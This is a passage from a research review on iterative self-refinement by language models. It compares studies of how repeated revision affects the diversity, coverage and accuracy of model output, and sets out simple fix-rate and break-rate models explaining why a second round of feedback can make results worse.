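Further rounds made the ideas more distinct without making them noticeably better, which is the reverse of trading diversity for polish. The rows come from separate trials, so they don't track the same ideas through revision, but a 17-point rise across this many ideas is unlikely to be chance.

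Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, found the opposite with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 rough ideas for each of ten topics, and every strategy drew on this shared pool. Two ideas counted as duplicates above a similarity of 0.82. The averages over ten runs were:

| Strategy | Duplicate rate | Judged strength | Strong ideas left after removing duplicates |
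|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 2.2% | 3.88 | 0 |
| Revise every idea in the final set | 23.8% | 6.39 | 21.8 |
| Revise four random ideas per topic | 18.6% | 6.00 | 22.2 |

In a final set of 50 ideas, revision raised the number of duplicates from about one to 12. The duplicate rate was also high when the ideas to revise were picked at random, so how they were picked can't explain it. Qwen scored its own ideas, but four models from other families also scored a sample of the revised ideas higher than the unrevised ones, at 7.01 versus 5.34.

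Despite the apparent trade-off in these results, someone who wanted good ideas would still be better off with revision. About 22 distinct revised ideas reached the threshold for a strong idea, while none of the unrevised ones did.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang asked for "diverse" ideas at the start but not in the revision prompt, which told the model to cut broad ideas down to a study of one or two weeks. The model also had a list of permitted data, baselines and metrics for each topic, so different ideas could end up sharing these details as it filled them in.

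The measure itself could also produce both results. As a simplification, treat the embedding of each idea as a part it shares with another idea plus a part of its own, with all of these parts at right angles. If S is the squared length of the shared part and D that of each idea's own part, then

similarity = S / (S + D)

With S = 1 and D = 0.2, the similarity is 0.83 and the two ideas count as duplicates. If revision adds different details to each and D rises to 0.4, the similarity falls to 0.71 and they count as distinct, even though their central idea is the same. If revision then gives both ideas the same dataset and metric, raising S to 2, the similarity returns to 0.83. A change in the duplicate rate therefore doesn't prove that the underlying ideas have changed.

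A third result comes from *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4 Turbo planned a story, wrote it, and took it through two rounds of review and revision. A separate copy of the model handled each step and was told to make the story as creative as possible. The team ran 24 of these chains on four writing prompts, plus a matching set in which a different person did each step. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between a story and the others written for the same prompt.

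Between the draft and the second revision, diversity rose by 0.024 in the model chains and fell by 0.11 in the human ones. The human stories were still far more varied, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.19 for the model stories. Independent readers saw no significant change in creativity over the revisions in either set. The model chains therefore showed neither the gain in creativity nor the loss of diversity that would be expected from a trade-off.

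The small rise may not reflect new ideas. A model labelled 44% of the AI contributors' operations as paraphrasing, and Li and colleagues warn that paraphrasing alone can raise an embedding-based score. In two of the model chains, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. One of these stories kept essentially the same plot from the draft to the first revision.

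The fall in the human chains shows that revision can narrow a set of stories even when no model is involved. When everyone revises towards the same prompt, the drafts that strayed furthest from it have the most to change. One draft had become a scene about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned it into a story about an AI waking up in a body, which was closer to the prompt, and readers' creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7.

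In a larger experiment, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 participants for new uses for car sensors, then had most of them refine their ideas with a language model. Industry experts rated the ideas higher when the model rewrote them, but the ideas became less diverse. When the model only asked questions and people did the rewriting, quality also improved and diversity increased. A second experiment, with 640 people and product ideas, supported these findings. But it also measured diversity with embeddings, so some of the loss of diversity could come from the model giving every idea the same style.

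In these experiments, ideas became less diverse after a model rewrote them if they were varied to begin with, and more diverse if they were alike. That would explain the disagreement, but four results from different tasks and prompts are too few to establish the pattern.

### Conversations between models

Much stronger claims about narrowing come from experiments in which models talk to each other. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues put three copies of a model into a conversation with no topic, task, roles or reward. The copies spoke in random order and could see recent messages and search a memory of older ones. They had no draft to improve and weren't asked for feedback.

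The main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each conversation lasted 1,000 rounds, but there were only three per model. The researchers split each one into blocks of ten rounds and measured several kinds of variety:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinct words used so far | Kept growing |
| Distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation | Levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds |
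| Distance between separate conversations by the same model | Stayed low |
| Vendi Score of equal-sized samples, divided by sample size | 0.716 in the first third, 0.696 in the last |
| Effective number of topics in a block | 2.4 in the first 100 rounds, 1.6 in the last 100 |

The best evidence that the range of ideas narrows is the 31% drop in the effective number of topics, which comes from word counts and doesn't depend on embeddings. The Vendi Score fell by only 3%. The two distance measures don't show a loss of variety by themselves. Distance from a starting point doesn't measure variety, and the separate conversations had little difference to lose because they all began with the same instructions and no topic.

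Human discussions ranged more widely. Reddit threads moved 0.14 further from their starting points than model conversations of the same length on the same topics. Reddit threads have more participants, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap to 0.126.

The models also didn't converge on one another. Late in the conversations, a classifier gave the correct model an average probability of 72% to 99%, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

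The researchers then tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually for 200 rounds with three conversations per model. These included changing the temperature, asking for diversity, assigning detailed personas, removing the memory, inserting unrelated passages and varying the number of speakers. None reliably restored a wide range of coherent ideas.

Mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group also produced no statistically reliable gain over groups of identical models. But the mixed group had only three conversations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

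Two interventions show that these measures can mislead. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This may be because embedding models represent near-random texts in similar ways. Training Qwen-7B with a reward for diversity moved its conversations further apart, but only because each had broken down into a different kind of nonsense.

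### Does this apply to revising a draft?

In refinement, as in these conversations, a model's output becomes part of its next input, and its defaults influence every step. A single model continuing from its own text showed the same early movement followed by levelling off, so a second speaker isn't essential. This makes the result more relevant to a model that revises its own work.

However, the Vendi Score fell between the first and last thirds of a 1,000-round conversation, while Madaan and colleagues stopped Self-Refine after at most four rounds. That fall is almost no evidence of what happens between a draft and its first revision.

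Repetition also has a different effect when a model works from a draft. The researchers found parts of Llama 3 8B that look up earlier sequences in the text and promote whatever followed them. In 61% of 759 such cases, the earlier continuation became the model's top prediction. This tendency could keep an open conversation returning to the same subjects, but in a revision the earlier text is the draft, so it would help preserve the draft's particular ideas and keep it different from other drafts.

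Criticism could widen the range of ideas, by asking for a more original plot, or narrow it, by sending every writer back to the same brief. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues studied a setting closer to revision, in which groups of models discussed and criticised ideas before writing a research proposal. Each type of group held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. Ideas became more varied over the rounds of a session, but variety across sessions depended on how the group was organised. Groups prompted to act as junior researchers produced more varied proposals (Vendi Score 8.08) than teams prompted to act as experts from different fields (4.65). A model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

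These scores compare types of group, so they don't show how much discussion changed a group's initial ideas. But they suggest that the way feedback is organised matters. Groups whose members wrote independently before talking also started with more varied ideas, which suggests the same. The section "Which ways of revising keep more of the breadth?" discusses this further in relation to blind peer feedback.

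A second experiment by Li and colleagues is the best evidence against treating revision like open conversation. A person wrote only the plan, and GPT-4 Turbo did all the writing, reviewing and revising. The resulting stories were more diverse than stories the model also planned, and remained so through both revisions. Their creativity ratings were just as high.

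## Do more capable models escape the trade-off?

Al Azher and colleagues suggest that model size partly explains the trade-off they found. They think a small model such as Llama 3 8B may lack the capacity to act on detailed feedback, while the more capable GPT-4o mini can use one round of it well. If they're right, the trade-off should mostly disappear with better models.

Their study can't establish this, because it never applied the same measure to both models after feedback. It reported coverage for Llama after one round of feedback, but only judge scores for GPT-4o mini over two rounds. Llama's judge scores used different criteria and a different scale. The conditions also differed, since only Llama had to follow another model's critiques, and GPT-4o mini can take in about 16 times as much text.

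### Twelve turns with four models

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave the same tasks and prompts to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) and Claude Sonnet 4. They set 50 tasks in each of three fields: proposing a scientific idea from a keyword, writing data-science code and solving very hard mathematics problems. For each task, the model answered once and then revised its answer 11 times.

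The revision prompts contained no critique. Three vague prompts asked the model to improve its answer, make it better or refine it. Two more in each field set a direction. They asked for a more novel or more practical idea, faster or more readable code, and a more detailed solution or an alternative method. According to the paper's main text, the vague prompts said that the model's answer "can be better", but the versions in the appendix call it "good". Telling a model that its solution is good could make it less likely to look for errors.

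For ideas, Javaji and colleagues measured lexical novelty, the share of two- and three-word phrases in a response that hadn't appeared earlier in the same conversation. They also measured each idea's distance from the first one with embeddings. At turn 12, the results were:

| Model | New phrases, "more novel" prompt | New phrases, "refine" prompt | Distance from first idea, "more novel" prompt |
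|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.645 | 0.734 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.812 | 0.495 | 0.657 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.618 | 0.370 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.384 |

Llama scored no higher than 0.084 with any prompt. When it was asked for more novelty, its final versions were more than 16 times as long as its first ideas, compared with about four times for Claude. This looks like good evidence for the capacity claim, since the small model seems to have padded its text while the large one kept adding new ideas.

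But the measure penalises a long text that keeps its earlier content. The first prompt asked for 100 to 200 words. If both models started with 150, Llama's last version had about 2,400 words and roughly 200 new phrases of each length, while Claude's had about 630 words and 530 new phrases. Claude would still be ahead in the number of new phrases, but by less than threefold instead of tenfold. The word limit was also no longer in the prompt when Llama exceeded it, because from turn 2 onwards the prompt contained only the last answer and the revision instruction.

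A low score isn't necessarily bad for breadth either, because a model that keeps its old points and adds a few will score low, while one that discards everything will score high. In one conversation about ocean currents, Claude first proposed swarms of tiny sensors to follow and map the currents. After repeated requests for novelty, it changed these to engineered plankton, then quantum-entangled organisms, and by turn 12 it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A model judge's originality score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 by turn 3, and its feasibility score fell from 5 to 1.

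Lexical novelty also measures change along a single chain of revisions, and Javaji and colleagues didn't compare ideas from separate conversations. Their result shows that the more capable models kept changing their text for longer, but it doesn't show whether they produced a wider range of ideas.

### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, Llama gained far more than Claude. Averaged over the prompts, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% at turn 1 to 40.5% at turn 12, while Claude's rose from 32.4% to 45.2%. Asking the models to elaborate on each step worked best, with Llama ending at 82%, Claude at 76% and GPT-OSS-20B at 74%. Asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%.

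Taken at face value, this contradicts the capacity claim, but there are reasons to doubt the size of Llama's gain. After turn 1, the model could see only the parts of the problem that its own solution repeated. With the elaboration prompt, only 1% of its phrases at turn 12 were new, although most newly correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. Correcting an answer may take only a few characters, but the reasoning behind it would presumably change too. On a different reasoning test, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped helping almost immediately.

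The grading could have inflated the gain. A Gemini model graded all 12 attempts in one prompt, which also included the reference solution. It was told to grade each attempt independently but could still have been biased toward later ones. Its average score for the soundness of Llama's reasoning rose from 1.34 to only 3.72 out of 10, which is low for a model that supposedly got 40% of the answers right. Grading every final answer separately, in random order, would show how much of the improvement is real.

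Javaji and colleagues scored code with unit tests rather than a judge. Claude passed 90% of tasks at turn 1 in the runs where it was later asked for speed, but its pass rate and GPT-OSS-20B's often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Claude was more capable than Llama but did more needless elaboration when prompts were vague. Its code grew more than fortyfold, compared with about fivefold for Llama's.

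The missing task description probably explains part of this collapse. A test may require a particular function name or output format, and without the description a model has no way to identify which parts of the code must stay unchanged. Models that rewrite more would be more likely to break such a requirement. The collapse wasn't universal. In one Llama conversation, the code passed at 10 of 12 turns, and the two failures came from an undefined name and an unclosed string. The judge's score for whether the code was suitably simple still fell from 7 to 1.

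### Coverage before and after self-refinement

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested coverage more directly by giving 34 models 1,000 problems, including bar exam essays, humanities exams and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, mostly drawn from reference answers. GPT-4.1 marked every version of an answer against the same checklist and agreed with human experts 90% of the time.

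In self-refinement, the model could revise its answer or stop if it found nothing to improve. In guided refinement, it received feedback on every item it had failed. Both allowed up to four revisions. The table gives the average share of items met and the share of problems on which the model met every item.

| Model | Items met, first answer | Items met after self-refinement | Every item met after self-refinement | Every item met after guided refinement |
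|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 11.5% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.1% | 34.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.6% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 64.2% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.5% | 64.8% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.4% | 58.6% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

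Within the Llama family, the capacity claim holds up fairly well. The 8B model lost 36% of its original coverage, the 70B model 17% and the 405B model 8%. The results also include this kind of figure for GPT-4o mini, which Al Azher and colleagues left out. GPT-4o mini still lost coverage, but less than Llama 3.1 8B. It lost 3% after one revision and 15% after four, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 27% after the first.

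The best models mostly avoided the loss without improving much. Part of their stability may come from revising less, since commercial reasoning models tended to stop earlier than open ones. Stopping is useful if a draft is already good, but it doesn't show that a model can improve a draft without losing anything. The clearest gains were in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0.

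GPT-5's coverage may have risen by 5.2 points simply because a second turn gave it another chance to finish answers that had been cut short. Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens. GPT-5's first answers met every item unusually often (27.5% of problems) but met fewer items on average than GPT-4.1's, which would make sense if some were incomplete.

The checklists also include items about correct calculations and valid proofs, so a lower score doesn't always mean a narrower answer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

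### Finding faults and fixing them

"Capacity" combines the abilities to find a draft's faults, fix them and leave the rest alone. The gap between self-refinement and guided refinement suggests that strong models fix faults well but often fail to find them. Claude Opus 4.1 met every item on 20.8% of problems when it had to find the faults itself, but on 98.4% with feedback. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% with the same help, so it also had trouble fixing them.

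In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models the full checklist but didn't say which items they had failed. After four revisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro met every item on 75.8% of problems, up from 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on 48.2%, up from 4.6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to identify what needs fixing.

That conclusion is plausible, but a checklist gives external feedback as well as directing attention, because its items can name a specific fact or conclusion from the reference answer. A model may have left out a point because it didn't know it, in which case more checking would not have helped. When models received feedback on half the items, they handled those well but made little progress on the other half.

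In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nineteen models that didn't have to find their own faults. A program checked each draft and reported every remaining violation, for example how many words to cut or which required word was missing. Each model had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the constraints at once. The success rates below are averages over three types of task.

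| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.1% |

The two best models of this group, both from 2026, almost always succeeded. Among the rest, larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than its 70B version and far better than Qwen3 32B. Better first drafts don't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B still led when other models revised the same drafts. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, it met the length and wording requirements in 85.4% of cases, compared with 8.3% for GLM-4 9B.

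Some models barely acted on correct feedback. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, the median change in length was zero. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also often left the length almost unchanged when told to cut words, but instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) largely fixed this.

These tasks test only fixing, not breadth. A text can have the right length and all the required words even if a revision has deleted half its arguments.

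### Leaving the rest alone

A simple formula shows why this third ability becomes more important as models improve. Let c be the draft's coverage, g the share of missing points that a revision adds, and b the break rate, counting only points that disappear completely:

change in coverage = (1 − c)g − cb

Suppose a revision adds 20% of the missing points. If the draft covers 35% of the reference list, coverage rises as long as the break rate, the share of covered points that the revision loses, is below 37%. If the draft covers 70%, the break rate has to be below 9%. A more capable model has fewer points left to add and more to lose, so it has to keep a larger share of its covered points to avoid lowering coverage.

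The same reasoning complicates comparisons of how much models gain. *TableSeek* (2026) reports that on a table-search task, Qwen3-30B raised its hit rate from 0.201 to 0.392 over seven rounds of refinement, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.306 to 0.368 in five rounds and then levelled off. The paper attributes the difference to capability, but the smaller model also started higher and had less left to find, and the two finished close together.

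In Lee and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fixed about 3% of unmet checklist items in its first revision and broke 6% of those it had met. In the second, it fixed 14% but broke 43%, and coverage fell from about 44% to 34%. Its reasoning was about 70% shorter after the first turn. Some later replies may also have commented on the earlier answer instead of repeating it in full, which would make points seem to disappear.

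The balance between what revision fixes and what it damages can be worse with smaller models. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a revision by Gemma 3 4B corrected many wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong. A training method based on such revisions worked much less well for a 1B model.

Newer models preserve documents much better. In the reversible-edit experiment by Laban and colleagues, the average similarity to the original after 20 edits was 14.7% for GPT-4o, 71.5% for GPT-5.4 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the damage came from a few large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such a failure occurred in 96% of GPT-4o's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The stronger models had these failures later and less often, but they didn't avoid small errors any better.

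GPT-5.4 still did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Even a strong model therefore has many chances to lose content in a long report. The edits in this experiment were also meant to preserve all the content, whereas a request to "improve" a draft lets the model drop points. A model that does well at preserving content could still narrow a text when asked to improve it.

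### Training a small model to refine

Small models can learn to refine better. In *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues first had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters revise their answers for three rounds with each of three prompts. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the final answers below the first ones in all nine combinations. Gemma 2 9B started with the highest score, 10.38, and dropped to between −2.44 and 3.03, depending on the prompt.

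They then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a method called EVOLVE. The model first learned from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, to write the better answer both directly and after seeing the worse one. Later, it refined its own answers to new questions, and the reward model's scores for these versions provided data for more training.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to a range of questions with those of a reference model.

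| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Single answer | After three rounds of self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| EVOLVE, fine-tuning stage only | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| Repeated preference training without refinement | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| EVOLVE, all stages | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because both models had the same size and the same score before refinement. One got worse when it revised and the other improved, so size can't be the only reason that small models refine badly. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where the fully trained model went from 71.9% to 73.6% on school-level problems and from 48.7% to 50.1% on harder ones.

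Zeng and colleagues didn't measure coverage or diversity, so the trained model may have learned mainly to add polish. The reward model scored whole answers, and nothing in the training specifically rewarded keeping a draft's points. The model also didn't become a reliable critic. It improved less when it had to evaluate its answer before each revision than when it rewrote the answer directly, which Zeng and colleagues attribute largely to weak self-evaluation.

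## Why can a second round of feedback make the result worse?

In the study by Al Azher and colleagues, most of the judge's scores for GPT-4o mini rose after one round of feedback and fell after a second. A simple model of revision narrows down the possible reasons why the same procedure would help once and then do harm.

### A model with two rates

This model is only an illustration. Suppose a share q of a text is good and the rest is flawed. A revision fixes each flawed part with probability f and breaks each good part with probability b, so

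change in q = f(1 − q) − bq

This has the same form as the coverage formula in the previous section, but q can stand for any kind of quality.

Suppose 70% of a draft is good (q = 0.70), and a revision fixes half of the flawed text (f = 0.5) but breaks a tenth of the good text (b = 0.1). The first revision fixes 0.15 of the text and breaks 0.07, so quality rises to 0.78. The second revision therefore starts with less flawed text to fix and more good text that it could break. At the same rates, it would raise quality to 0.812. But if the easy flaws are gone and f drops to 0.2, it fixes 0.044 and breaks 0.078, so quality falls to 0.746.

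Constant rates can't produce this reversal. They give

qₜ = q* − (1 − f − b)ᵗ (q* − q₀), where q* = f/(f + b)

As long as f + b is below 1, the gap between quality and the plateau q* shrinks every round and never changes sign. A text that starts below the plateau keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts, and one that starts above it keeps getting worse. With f = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the plateau is 0.833. If f + b were above 1, quality could overshoot the plateau and come back, but a flawed part would then be more likely to be good after revision than a part that was already good, which would be strange.

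Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same curve for accuracy in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched five actual rounds in tests using eight models and eight benchmarks. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies. Each new prompt contained only the question and the latest answer, so constant rates are more plausible there than in a loop with a growing history of feedback.

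The score can therefore rise and then fall only if f is lower, b is higher or the score is noisy. In the example, the second round makes the result worse if f drops below about 0.35 or b rises above about 0.14.

The fix rate can drop that far without any change in the model. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of being fixed, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average fix rate is 0.5, as before. The first revision removes most of the easy flaws but few of the hard ones. Even if the newly broken parts are again half easy and half hard, f is only 0.28 in the second round, and quality falls from 0.78 to 0.764. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) makes a similar argument about differences between models, proposing that stronger ones make deeper errors that resist correction.

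A model may break correct answers more often as its prompt gets longer. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by a Mistral model. The experiment tested only one revision, but later rounds of feedback also add text to the prompt.

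Selection could raise the break rate too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse over successive rounds at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. Many of those answers probably remain because the model has already judged them wrong, so they are the ones it is most likely to misjudge again.

Some declines are too small to need an explanation. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revised an agent's written instructions based on the results of running them. The agent's success rate went from 67.3% to 70.7%, then 76.6%, then 75.3%. These percentages imply about 150 test tasks, so the final drop amounts to two tasks. If a score is high partly by luck, the next one will tend to be lower even if quality hasn't changed. Self-bias can instead hide a real decline, because the model overrates its own revisions.

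### Revising without new information

One explanation for a low fix rate is that a model rereading its own answer has no new facts to work with. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for this. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after the first round but rose to 90.0% after the second.

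Huang and colleagues also reran Self-Refine's constrained-generation task. With the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a more informative first prompt, the draft scored 81.8% and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%. Part of the original gain therefore came from instructions that the original first prompt had left out.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues compared models with people. In the first pass, each person or model answered a question. In the second, they saw the question again together with an earlier answer, either their own or another's, and had to agree or disagree with it. They received no feedback. The three tasks were:

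- guessing the rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied each of 908 film reviews
- matching the given answer to each of 709 mathematics questions, which could be wrong, with one of four explanations
- answering 250 questions about the timing and order of events

The table shows the first and second passes. For film ratings, a lower error is better.

| Reviser | Film ratings, mean squared error | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
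|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

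People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at film ratings and changed little on the other two. People had more room to improve on film ratings and the order of events. But starting quality can't explain the difference in mathematics, where people and Claude both started at 83%, and people gained five points while Claude lost more than one.

Revising was also usually no better than starting again. Over ten runs, four of the five models did about as well in mathematics when they revised an answer as when they wrote a new one without seeing the first, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. On film ratings, all five models did worse when revising. The paper reports that no model gained significantly from revision on any task, but its results include a significant gain for Claude on ordering events, from 53.0% to 54.8%.

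Tao and colleagues think that revision pulls answers towards a model's defaults. To test this, they had each model write several new explanations for every mathematics question and averaged their embeddings. After revision, all five models' explanations moved closer to this average, while people's moved slightly further away. This looks like mode narrowing, because if revising were the same as starting again, the second explanation should be about as far from the average as the first. But the new explanations also came from the second pass, so some of the shift may come from a format they share with the revised ones.

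A pull towards the default would do the most harm on film ratings, because the models' default ratings cover a narrower range than the real ones. The prompt also contributed. With instructions to revise only if they found a specific error, models revised far less often, and the loss on film ratings shrank but didn't disappear.

The models must also have had trouble finding errors, fixing them, or both, because a lack of new information can't be the whole explanation. People revising their own answers had no new information either. A mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it, so a second attempt could help by allowing more thought.

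Models could partly identify their wrong answers in mathematics, where they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. To test separately whether models could fix their errors, the researchers told each model whether its mathematics answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. Picking at random from the three remaining options would correct 33.3%, so only two models clearly beat guessing. For the weaker models, most of the benefit of being told came from leaving correct answers alone.

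The same study followed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 through as many as five passes on the mathematics questions. It measured each round's gain in bits:

gain = log₂(p after / p before)

where p is the share of ten runs that give the correct answer. A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, is a gain of 0.26 bits. After the first revision, gains were close to zero whether a model revised its own answer, combined two of its own answers or worked from the other model's answer. The two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions, but even that didn't produce lasting gains. A stronger model's answer helped only in the first step.

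The two newest models in the study also lost a little accuracy in one revision. GPT-5 mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. These results are good evidence that f can become very small after one round, but they don't show the sharp second-round decline that some other experiments do.

### Over-editing good drafts

By the coverage formula, the better a draft is, the higher the fix rate must be relative to the break rate for a revision to help. Reitich points out how fast this requirement grows. The fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate at q = 0.75, and more than 19 times at q = 0.95. A first round that improves a text therefore makes it harder for a second round to improve it further.

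In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems and broke 19.1% of its correct ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points from 17.4%. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its correct ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89.3% and had far more correct answers to break than wrong ones to fix.

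The 17.4% score is suspiciously low for school mathematics. Zhang found that token limits and the way a program extracts answers can distort such scores, so some of the 8B model's gain may come from incomplete or badly formatted first answers. Across 29 models and three tasks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations. More forceful instructions to change the answer also did more harm than good on the reading questions.

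In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) found over-editing in translation. Seven open models translated 1,000 English and 1,000 German sentences from parliamentary records, each into three other languages. Every model then gave feedback on every model's translations, and the model that wrote each translation revised it. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100 from xCOMET, a trained metric that here compared each translation with its source sentence, without a human reference.

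| Translator | Draft | Revised with its own feedback | Revised, average over all seven critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.26 | 75.16 | 78.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.56 | 80.70 | 81.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.66 | 81.89 | 82.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.76 | 82.49 | 83.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.84 | 82.72 | 82.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.60 | 83.47 | 83.41 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.55 | 83.39 | 82.85 |
| Average | 83.46 | 81.40 | 82.13 |

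Only Qwen2.5-7B improved on average. The three translators with the best drafts each lost more than two points, while Mistral, with the worst drafts, lost less than one when the feedback came from all seven critics. Language pairs with better drafts also tended to do worse after feedback. German-to-Chinese translations started at 70.9 and gained 3.3 points, while English-to-Spanish ones started at 87.6 and lost 5.0. English-to-German drafts started even higher, at 90.8, but lost only 2.0, so draft quality doesn't fully explain the changes in score.

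The feedback seems to have caused much of the damage, because scores rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700 when the translators saw the source and their draft again without any feedback. The feedback may not have been very good, since the critics' prompt asked only for a score and the translators received whatever explanation came with it.

Detailed feedback also led to worse revisions than short feedback. Liu and colleagues had a model write a short and a detailed version of each of 29,400 critiques, keeping the score, main issue and recommendation the same. Revisions based on the short versions scored 83.30, and those based on the detailed ones scored 80.67. The short versions led to higher scores for all 42 combinations of translator and language pair, and also on a second metric applied to a smaller sample. Extra detail may give a translator more things to change, including things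 that were fine, but the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

A smaller experiment, with three translators, two critics and two language pairs, added a second round of feedback. Liu and colleagues don't report draft scores for these sentences, so the first column below uses each translator's average on the full set for the same two language pairs.

| Translator | Draft (full set) | After round one | After round two |
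|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.9 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Average | 80.5 | 81.9 | 78.8 |

If the smaller set of sentences was about as hard as the full set, quality rose and then fell for all three translators. The 3.2-point fall in the second round is statistically significant and doesn't depend on the estimate.

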